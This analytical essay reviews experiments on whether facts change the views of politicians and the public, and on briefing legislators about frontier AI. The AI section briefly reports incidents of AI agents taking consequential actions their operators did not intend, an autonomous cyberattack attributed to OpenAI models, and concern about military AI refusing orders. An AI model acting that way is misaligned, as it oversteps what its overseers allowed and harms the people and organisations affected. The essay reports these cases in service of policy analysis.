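Christensen and Moynihan came close to a fair test of politicians' skill at explaining away facts. They showed 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public a table about two suppliers of care for the elderly and asked which performed better. The table gave absolute numbers, so participants had to work out that 83.0% of one supplier's users were satisfied, compared with 74.7% of the other's. When the suppliers were labelled only "A" and "B", participants' politics made little difference to their answers. When one was labelled municipal and the other private, a distinction Danish parties have fought over for decades, participants were more likely to answer correctly if the figures suited their views.

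Some participants in each group also had to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The table below shows the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose attitudes conflicted most with the figures and for those whose attitudes best fitted the figures.

| | Most unwelcome figures | Most welcome figures | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
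| Politicians, no argument required | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians, argument required | 44% | 98% | 54 |
| Public, no argument required | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public, argument required | 47% | 81% | 34 |

When politicians didn't have to argue, they read both kinds of figures more accurately than the public did, which partly supports the view that officials are better at interpreting evidence. They also appeared less biased, but that difference could be due to chance. Having to argue made politicians more biased and seems to have made the public less biased, although the evidence for the effect on the public is weak (p = 0.09). The difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

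In a second experiment, which used figures on schools, councillors who had to argue for their answer spent 21% longer looking at the figures, so inattention does not explain why politicians became more biased. They may have spent the extra time looking for ways to defend what they already thought.

Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn this habit on the job. If it came only from an interest in politics, the most politically interested citizens should have reacted like politicians, but they were the ones whose bias fell. Having to argue had no effect on councillors first elected the year before, but a clear effect on those with at least five years in office. When the figures were unwelcome, experienced councillors more often wrote about something else, such as fairness or staff training. This explanation is plausible, but councillors who keep winning elections may have been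 good at defending their views from the start.

The instructions also asked participants what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent, which encouraged them to act as advocates. Explaining their reasoning to a neutral auditor might have had a different effect. Council debates are more like persuading an opponent, so it may be better to brief politicians privately, before they have to defend a position.

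Getting more information can have a similar effect to having to argue. In the experiment by Baekgaard and colleagues, additional evidence strengthened politicians' bias but not the public's.

### A disappointing trial

Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, compared how policymakers and the public react to bad news about a policy. Several American states offer parents a small sum for opening a college savings account. Briscese and List worked with the Illinois State Treasurer's Office to email 7,500 residents, offering each nothing, $10, $50 or $100. Only four people opened an account, including one who had been offered nothing.

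They then surveyed 143 policymakers, mostly from state agencies that run such programmes, and 1,200 members of the public. Everyone guessed the results, and accurate guesses could win a gift card. Policymakers expected 5% of the people offered nothing to open an account, and the public expected 8%. The true figure was one in 1,875, or about 0.05%, so the policymakers' experience had reduced their error, but their estimate was still about a hundred times too high.

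A random half of the policymakers and two-thirds of the public participants then saw the real results. Afterwards, everyone forecast the results of a larger trial with 150,000 people, divided an imaginary $100,000 budget between four projects, and said whether such incentives generally work.

| | Policymakers: not shown results | Policymakers: shown results | Public: not shown results | Public: shown results |
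| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest effect expected from any incentive in the larger trial | 19.5 points | 1.1 points | 34.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Budget share for trying something different | 21% | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| Budget share for expanding the incentives | 19% | 13% | 27% | 18% |
| Think such incentives generally work | 71% | 59% | 75% | 37% |

The figures for the public leave out a third group, who also read an explanation of why disappointing results are useful. The last row shows Briscese and List's regression results converted back into percentages.

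Policymakers and the public changed their forecasts and budgets in very similar ways. Seeing the results lowered the largest expected effect by 94% among policymakers and 87% among the public, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the policymakers worked on these programmes, so if officials were especially bad at accepting unwelcome facts, the problem should have shown up here.

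But the two groups drew different general conclusions. The share who thought such incentives work fell by 38 percentage points among the public and by 12 among policymakers, and the policymakers' drop is too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two drops is about 26 points, with a standard error of about 9. Briscese and List conclude that both groups learned the lesson, but policymakers seem to have believed the result without changing their view of incentives in general very much.

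This might be stubbornness, since policymakers whose organisations used such incentives were less likely than the others to call them ineffective. It might also be good judgment, since the results of an email to thousands of strangers, many of whom may have had no young children, are weak evidence about the effect of offering $50 to the parents of a newborn. The surveys also used different answer scales, five points for policymakers and seven for the public, which could account for part of the gap.

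Briscese and List also report that the disappointing results made policymakers less keen on experiments, but not the public. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary makes the stronger claim that policymakers came to question "even the scientific approach in general". The evidence for this is weak. Policymakers' average interest in attending a meeting about joint research was 60% if they had seen the results and 67% if they had not (p = 0.09). Among those who had seen the results, 4% clicked on links about policy trials, compared with 11% of those who had not (p = 0.06), a gap of about five people. The policymakers who had seen the results also wanted to spend more on new trials, which is evidence against a loss of interest.

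The comparison with the public is even weaker. Members of the public had no meeting to attend, and whatever they had seen, only about 1% clicked on the links, so the click rate could hardly fall. They mostly showed their support for experiments by answering a question about it, which takes little effort.

If policymakers do dislike disappointing trials, one reason may be fear of a public backlash, which citizens don't face. Members of the public who saw the results lost some trust in the competence of the agency behind the trial. Briscese and List (2026) have planned a second experiment to test this and other explanations. They will ask policymakers whether they expect a backlash, and tell some of them how reliable the disappointing study is. The experiment will include no members of the public, so it cannot show whether officials differ from them.

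### Other experiments on both groups

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 effects from 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiments on ordinary people and on political elites, including politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups differed significantly on 39 of the effects (24%), and on only 19 (12%) after a correction for the number of comparisons.

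This suggests that politicians and citizens respond alike, but two groups will also look alike if an experiment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that few of the experiments had clear effects on either group. They removed comparisons that could not test the question, such as placebos, and combined similar ones. The two groups then differed on 43% of the 28 remaining effects that were significant for the public, and on 63% of the 30 that were significant for elites.

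These percentages probably exaggerate how often the groups differ. Many of the elite samples were small, so the statistically significant effects on elites are probably overestimates, which widens the measured gap with the public. The true share of effective treatments that work differently on the two groups is probably between Kertzer's 12% and the 63%, a range too wide to be very informative.

The studies covered many things besides informing people, including well-known psychological biases and hypothetical foreign crises. The percentages count differences between the groups in either direction, so they don't show which group responds more. They do make it less likely that officials think in an entirely different way from the public. So does the correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' answers when researchers had not tried to influence them.

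### What happens when voters get the facts

The most thorough field test of informing the public is Metaketa I, a set of coordinated trials organised by EGAP and reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019). The researchers planned seven trials with the same kind of treatment and outcome, and published their analysis plan in advance. One in India was not completed, leaving two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, the researchers privately gave voters facts about their politicians' performance, such as whether auditors had found irregularities in a mayor's accounts.

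Voters lacked the information, since the correlation between their beliefs about politicians' performance and the facts was only 0.05. But learning the facts had little effect on their votes. Across 24,007 observations, news that was better than voters expected raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2). Bad news, which should have reduced support, raised it by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5).

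The reasoning seems to have failed around the third premise. On average, the information did not detectably change voters' opinions of politicians' honesty or effort, and in some of the trials many voters may not have understood it. Three of the teams also gave voters the information in public settings, where everyone could see that their neighbours had heard it too. Good news had a large effect in these settings, though most of that effect came from one trial.

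The contrast between officials and voters is smaller than it looks. Metaketa I could reliably detect only effects on voters of about 5 percentage points or more, and its confidence intervals are consistent with effects of about 3 points in the expected direction. Inviting Brazilian mayors to the session on tax reminders raised adoption by an estimated 3.8 points. Changing a vote and adopting a policy are too different for these numbers to show which group responds more to information, but neither result supports the claim that officials respond strongly and voters do not respond at all.

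Informing the public looks more effective in surveys than in elections. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) notes that older research cast doubt on whether facts could change political attitudes, while recent work finds that people typically shift their views towards the evidence. The effects on what they want from government are usually small. In a review of randomised experiments, evidence that a policy works raised public support for it by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 50% and 54% support. Experiments that corrected people's beliefs about inequality often found no significant change in the policies they favoured, and Thal found much the same when he corrected politicians' beliefs about hardship.

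The effectiveness of correcting false beliefs about science is more disputed. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defend their conclusion that such corrections are not successful on average. They found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. The effect in the review of policy evidence was smaller, at 0.11, and counts as a success only because the estimate is more precise. In *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), Simmons objects to all such averages, partly because they almost always include badly designed studies.

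One effect on officials looks much larger than these averages. In the experiment that Good Authority describes, their support for policies rose by one point. If their answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about half a standard deviation, more than four times the average effect of policy evidence on the public. But the officials saw strong evidence on only four subjects, while the average for the public covers many policies and messages of varying quality. Unless citizens read the same material, nobody can tell whether the officials were more open-minded or just saw better evidence.

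### The two groups at each premise

The studies that tested both groups with the same material cover only part of the chain.

| Premise | Closest comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They lack the information | Forecasts of the savings trial | Both groups far too optimistic, the public more so |
| They take it in | No comparable evidence | Unknown |
| They believe it | The savings trial and the Danish care figures | Similar forecasts, but policymakers' general views changed less; politicians more accurate until they had to argue |
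| They decide differently | The imaginary budget | Similar changes; no comparison of real decisions |
| The decision becomes policy | No comparable evidence | Unknown |

Emails provide the closest thing to a comparison of uptake. More than half of the 150,000 Illinois residents in Briscese and List's larger trial opened the email about savings accounts, and about 2% clicked on the link. In the trial by Purtle and colleagues, between 15% and 23% of state legislators opened each email about child maltreatment, and 2% to 3% clicked on the brief. Legislators may be pickier about what they open, but the comparison is not fair because the residents' email was about saving for college and sometimes offered money, while the legislators' emails were about policy research.

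Real decisions are harder to compare because officials and citizens rarely make the same ones. Local referendums are a possible exception, since in some places councillors vote on a proposal before residents do. Researchers could send the same brief to councillors in some towns and to residents in others, choosing the towns at random, and compare the votes with those in towns where nobody received it. This would show which group's votes changed more, but not how mayors and civil servants respond when they can decide without a vote.

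## Briefing policymakers on frontier AI

Many organisations now brief officials on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether these briefings change what officials decide. The closest is a 2021 experiment on how to interest state legislators in AI policy. The rest of the evidence comes from surveys and the briefers' own records.

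### Emails about AI to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six emails at random. Two told a story, two offered expert information, and two gave only background on the think tank. The emails presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. The emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

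The researchers counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, compared with the background emails. Legislators engaged equally with the competition and ethics versions, and Schiff and Schiff report that this held for both parties.

These are relative increases, which can be small in absolute terms. If 5% of offices had engaged with the background emails, 6.4% would have engaged with expert information and 6.7% with stories. At those rates, and with three groups of equal size, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between stories and expert information only of at least 2 percentage points. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories are just as effective as expert information, but either could be noticeably better.

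Differences in the links may also explain some of the increase. The background emails linked to the think tank's website, while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet, which a curious legislator might open without caring more about AI policy. Webinar registrations are a fairer comparison because every group received the same invitation.

The experiment tested the second premise of the information deficit model, that officials take information in. It did not test the later premises, because it did not measure what legislators believed afterwards or how they voted. Messages that attract attention can even reduce agreement. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) found that stories about public investment in childcare could reduce state legislators' support for it.

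The emails also went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had used a general-purpose AI model. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, and there are now far fewer such states. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025. An introductory email would probably interest fewer legislators today, though news about AI could increase their interest.

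### What officials know and think about AI

The most detailed survey of legislators' views on AI is nearly as old. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, was published in January 2026, but the 129 state legislators answered its survey between December 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

About 65% of these legislators wanted to start regulating AI straight away, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, with no clear difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more, so it may have missed smaller party differences on the first two questions.

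Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed, and found that bipartisan support tended to shrink as proposals became more demanding. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial passed unanimously after its sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, leaving only transparency rules. All four proposals became law, so the study provides little evidence about proposals that failed because the parties disagreed.

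Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll in which most of the 40 Ohio legislators who responded used AI in their work. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 40% preferred the states, 28% preferred the federal government and 24% were undecided. These percentages are consistent with replies from 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so a few more replies could have changed them a lot.

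British politicians also seemed to know little about AI until recently. Only 23% of MPs in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) judged that 80–85% of the UK parliamentarians in those briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. This is one adviser's impression, and the politicians who agreed to meet could be more interested in AI than their colleagues or more aware that they need help with it.

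Basic awareness has probably risen since then. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament about several incidents in which AI agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The minister also said that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A US senator sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack by its models on another company, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

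A politician who has heard of these incidents may still lack the facts a particular decision needs. At a congressional discussion in April, described in Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members raised worries as different as fake pornography, leaks of government data and military AI that might refuse orders. Facts about AI also go out of date unusually fast. If the length of the tasks doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of

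2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

in a year. The first premise, that officials lack the information, could therefore hold again for someone who had an excellent briefing last autumn.

### Who briefs officials now

The most detailed public record of AI briefings comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, ControlAI adviser García Martínez reports giving 140 introductory briefings in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them in person.

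ControlAI's pitch relies heavily on a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. García Martínez recommends showing a politician the list of signatories before explaining the risk, because the politician has little reason to trust an adviser they have just met. The adviser also uses polls and press articles to show that the public cares, and asks the politician to sign ControlAI's own statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

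lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by May 2026, 93 in Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The House of Lords also held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026.

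In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government declined, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

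Governments also produce their own evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the minister's figure on cyber tasks came from its results. The government later announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The institute's work may have contributed to that decision, but the incidents would have alarmed ministers anyway.

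Some US congressional offices host an expert for a year. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, describes working for Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024 as one of six AI specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Washington. Wagstaff analysed AI bills, trained the office's staff to use AI and helped develop a bill on teaching consumers about AI. Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced the bill in July 2024, but it did not pass. Senators reintroduced it the next year as part of a larger bill.

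A fellow provides an office with both labour and information, so the bill is not clear evidence that Kelly learned something and changed his mind. A senator who takes on an AI specialist may already want to introduce AI bills and only need someone to write them.

### What the signatures cannot show

In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, Andrea (2026) writes that the organisation has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly on extinction risk works. ControlAI has shown that a small team without contacts can get well over a hundred politicians to attend a briefing on an unfamiliar subject, which few email campaigns achieve. It is harder to tell whether the briefings changed their minds without knowing what similar politicians would have done without a briefing.

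Some of those who signed may already have been worried about AI and wanted a way to say so. Others may have signed because an adviser asked them in person. Even a random comparison group would not show whether the briefing led politicians to sign if the group never saw the statement, since few would sign it unseen. A fairer comparison would be with politicians who received the statement and a personal request to sign it, but no briefing.

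The rate of signing also rose over time. About one in three of the first 70 politicians whom García Martínez briefed signed, so something like 60% of those in later meetings must have signed for the overall rate to reach 48.5%. The advisers may have become more persuasive, but García Martínez mentions that existing supporters were introducing colleagues, more constituents were writing to their MPs, and the harms of AI were becoming harder to ignore. The signatures therefore reflect pressure and the example of colleagues as well as information.

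lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast, at about 94 a year. The comparison is useful for judging the campaign's efficiency, but it can't show how many of ControlAI's supporters would have taken the same position anyway, because the campaigns took place in different years and had different demands. lgonza acknowledges this and that signatures are not the same as policy.

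ControlAI could get much better evidence at little cost as it expands to other countries. Its advisers cannot meet every politician at once, so they could invite them in random order. After six months, they could compare the speeches, questions and votes of the politicians they had invited with those of the politicians still waiting. Congressional fellowships could be tested in a similar way, since Wagstaff counts 36 fellows for about 90 openings. A lottery among offices that would suit a fellow equally well would create a comparison group, although detecting anything smaller than a very large effect would take several years of fellows.

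### A reporting form and a licensing law

Informing officials seems to work best when they face a specific choice that is cheap, has few opponents and is theirs to make. The decision to send tax reminder letters in Brazil met all these conditions. Only some decisions about AI come close to meeting them.

Under one proposal, a government agency publishes a form that companies can use to report incidents where an AI system did something dangerous that nobody intended. Under another, a law requires companies to get a licence before they train or release the most capable models.

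| | Voluntary incident-reporting form | Licensing law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | A few staff to read the reports, and some of the companies' time | A regulator with scarce technical skills, and possible delays to new models |
| Dispute among experts | Mostly about what counts as an incident | About how large the risks are, and whether licences would reduce them |
| Organised opposition | Probably little, if reports are confidential | Probably strong, from companies and investors |
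| Who can decide | A minister or the head of an agency | A legislature, usually with the government's support |

A good brief might be enough to get the form adopted. An official who learned from it that such incidents happen, or that nobody collects reports of them, would have an obvious reason to act. She would still have to judge for herself whether the form would help, whereas the Brazilian mayors saw results from trials of the letter they were considering. The form would be more likely to last if an agency added it to an existing system for reporting cyberattacks. American cities were much more likely to keep changes to letters they already sent than to keep sending new letters.

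The licensing law is harder because an official can believe everything in the brief and still oppose it. She might think licences would protect large companies from smaller rivals, or that developers would move abroad. A brief that only described dangerous incidents would address neither objection. She would also face organised opposition if she supported the law. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 US elections, partly to unseat politicians they considered unsupportive of AI development.

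In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*, 71% of British respondents supported a licensing regime, but ControlAI commissioned the poll to support its campaign, and respondents may have known little about what licences would involve. Legislators in New Mexico seem to have responded to polls of their districts, so showing MPs similar results from their own constituencies might influence some of them.

The British government's record suggests that a lack of information is not the main obstacle to an AI law. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but Rough notes that it had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister acknowledged that AI's advancing capabilities bring serious risks, then restated the policy of leaving most regulation to existing bodies. Ministers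 may know of costs or political problems that they have not discussed in public and that another briefing on the risks would not remove.

American state legislators may also lose the power to set AI rules. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) describes a White House plan for a federal standard that would override state AI rules. If Congress adopted the standard, a state legislator persuaded by a briefing to support licensing might be unable to enact it.

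### A trial with 150 legislators

A simple trial of an AI briefing would probably fail to detect even a large effect. Suppose a research group lists 150 legislators and invites a random 75 to a briefing on an AI bill. Of those invited, 40% attend. Half of the legislators would support the bill without a briefing, and attending raises support by 10 percentage points. The expected difference between the invited and uninvited groups is

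0.40 × 10 = 4 points

and the standard error of that difference is

√(0.25/75 + 0.25/75) ≈ 0.08, or 8 points

The trial would have only about an 8% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. There is a 31% chance that the invited group would support the bill less than the uninvited group, which a careless reader might take to mean that the briefing had backfired. A significant positive result would overstate the true difference at least fourfold.

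With the same uptake, the researchers would need about 4,900 legislators, or about two-thirds of all U.S. state legislators, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If they visited legislators in their offices and everyone agreed to listen, they would need only 784.

They could do better still by briefing each legislator on several bills chosen at random, as Zelizer did with bills on veterans' affairs. Suppose a legislature has 16 AI bills, and each of the 150 legislators gets a briefing on a random four of them. The researchers can then compare 600 pairs of a legislator and a bill with a briefing to 1,800 pairs without one. If half of the pairs would lead to cosponsorship anyway, and each legislator's decisions are independent of one another, the standard error is

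√(0.25/600 + 0.25/1,800) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points

The trial could reliably detect an effect of about 7 points and would almost certainly detect a 10-point effect. Finding enough bills should be possible in many states, since legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, or about 20 per state.

This design is weaker for AI than for veterans' affairs, because a legislator who learns in a briefing on one bill how companies test their models may apply that knowledge to the other 15. The briefing would then look less effective than it was. The researchers could check for this by giving another group of legislators an equally long briefing on an unrelated subject. Comparing the two groups would also test whether a friendly visit is enough to win support for a bill.

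The researchers should ask all the legislators factual questions before and after the briefings, and find out who else has been briefing them. Nobody in the comparison group would be completely uninformed. According to lgonza, British ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025. A trial would therefore measure the effect of one more briefing on top of the others.

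### Persuading beyond the evidence

A briefing can change a legislator's beliefs and make them less accurate. Researchers could check Brazilian mayors' beliefs about reminder letters against the results of trials, but no trial can measure the risk of extinction from superintelligence. A legislator therefore has few ways to notice that a briefing has made her too worried about that risk or not worried enough.

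Briefings on superintelligence differ in how certain they are. García Martínez writes that it "cannot be developed safely or controllably". The House of Commons Library's briefing says that people still debate whether superintelligence is possible and whether it would be impossible to control. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep such a system under control. This is easier to defend than García Martínez's claim, because a problem nobody has solved may still have a solution. Sobel's claim may be enough to justify a ban for now, but legislators should know which of the two claims they are relying on.

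The 2023 statement is good evidence that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously. But it includes no estimate of how likely extinction is, and signing it did not commit anyone to a ban or a licensing law. A politician who has just read a list of its famous signatories could easily assume that they all support whatever the adviser proposes next.

Advocates can also gradually come to overstate their case without saying anything they know to be false. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, and treats politicians' willingness to sign as the most important measure of success. Over many meetings, this will favour the examples that win signatures, whether or not they make politicians better informed. García Martínez insists on honesty and on telling every party the same thing, but neither rule prevents this. Company lobbyists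 have the same problem, since they have a financial reason to choose whatever makes AI sound safe and profitable. Officials seem poorly protected against either group, because in earlier experiments they paid little attention to the quality of studies.

A trial could measure whether a briefing overstates a risk by asking legislators to estimate its probability before and after. In a hypothetical example, the median expert in a survey puts the chance of some AI disaster at 5%, and a legislator starts at 1%. If she says 4% after the briefing, she has moved most of the way to the experts' view, but if she says 30%, she has moved more than seven times as far as the survey would justify. The median expert may be wrong, but briefers who leave legislators far more worried than most experts should have to explain why, as should a company whose briefing leaves them at zero.

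The researchers could also randomly assign some legislators to hear only an advocate, others to hear only a neutral briefing from the legislature's library, and others to hear the advocate followed by a well-informed critic. If the advocate had much less effect on legislators who also heard the critic, the advocate may have left out something important. Or the critic may have misled them, which is another reason to ask factual questions at the end.
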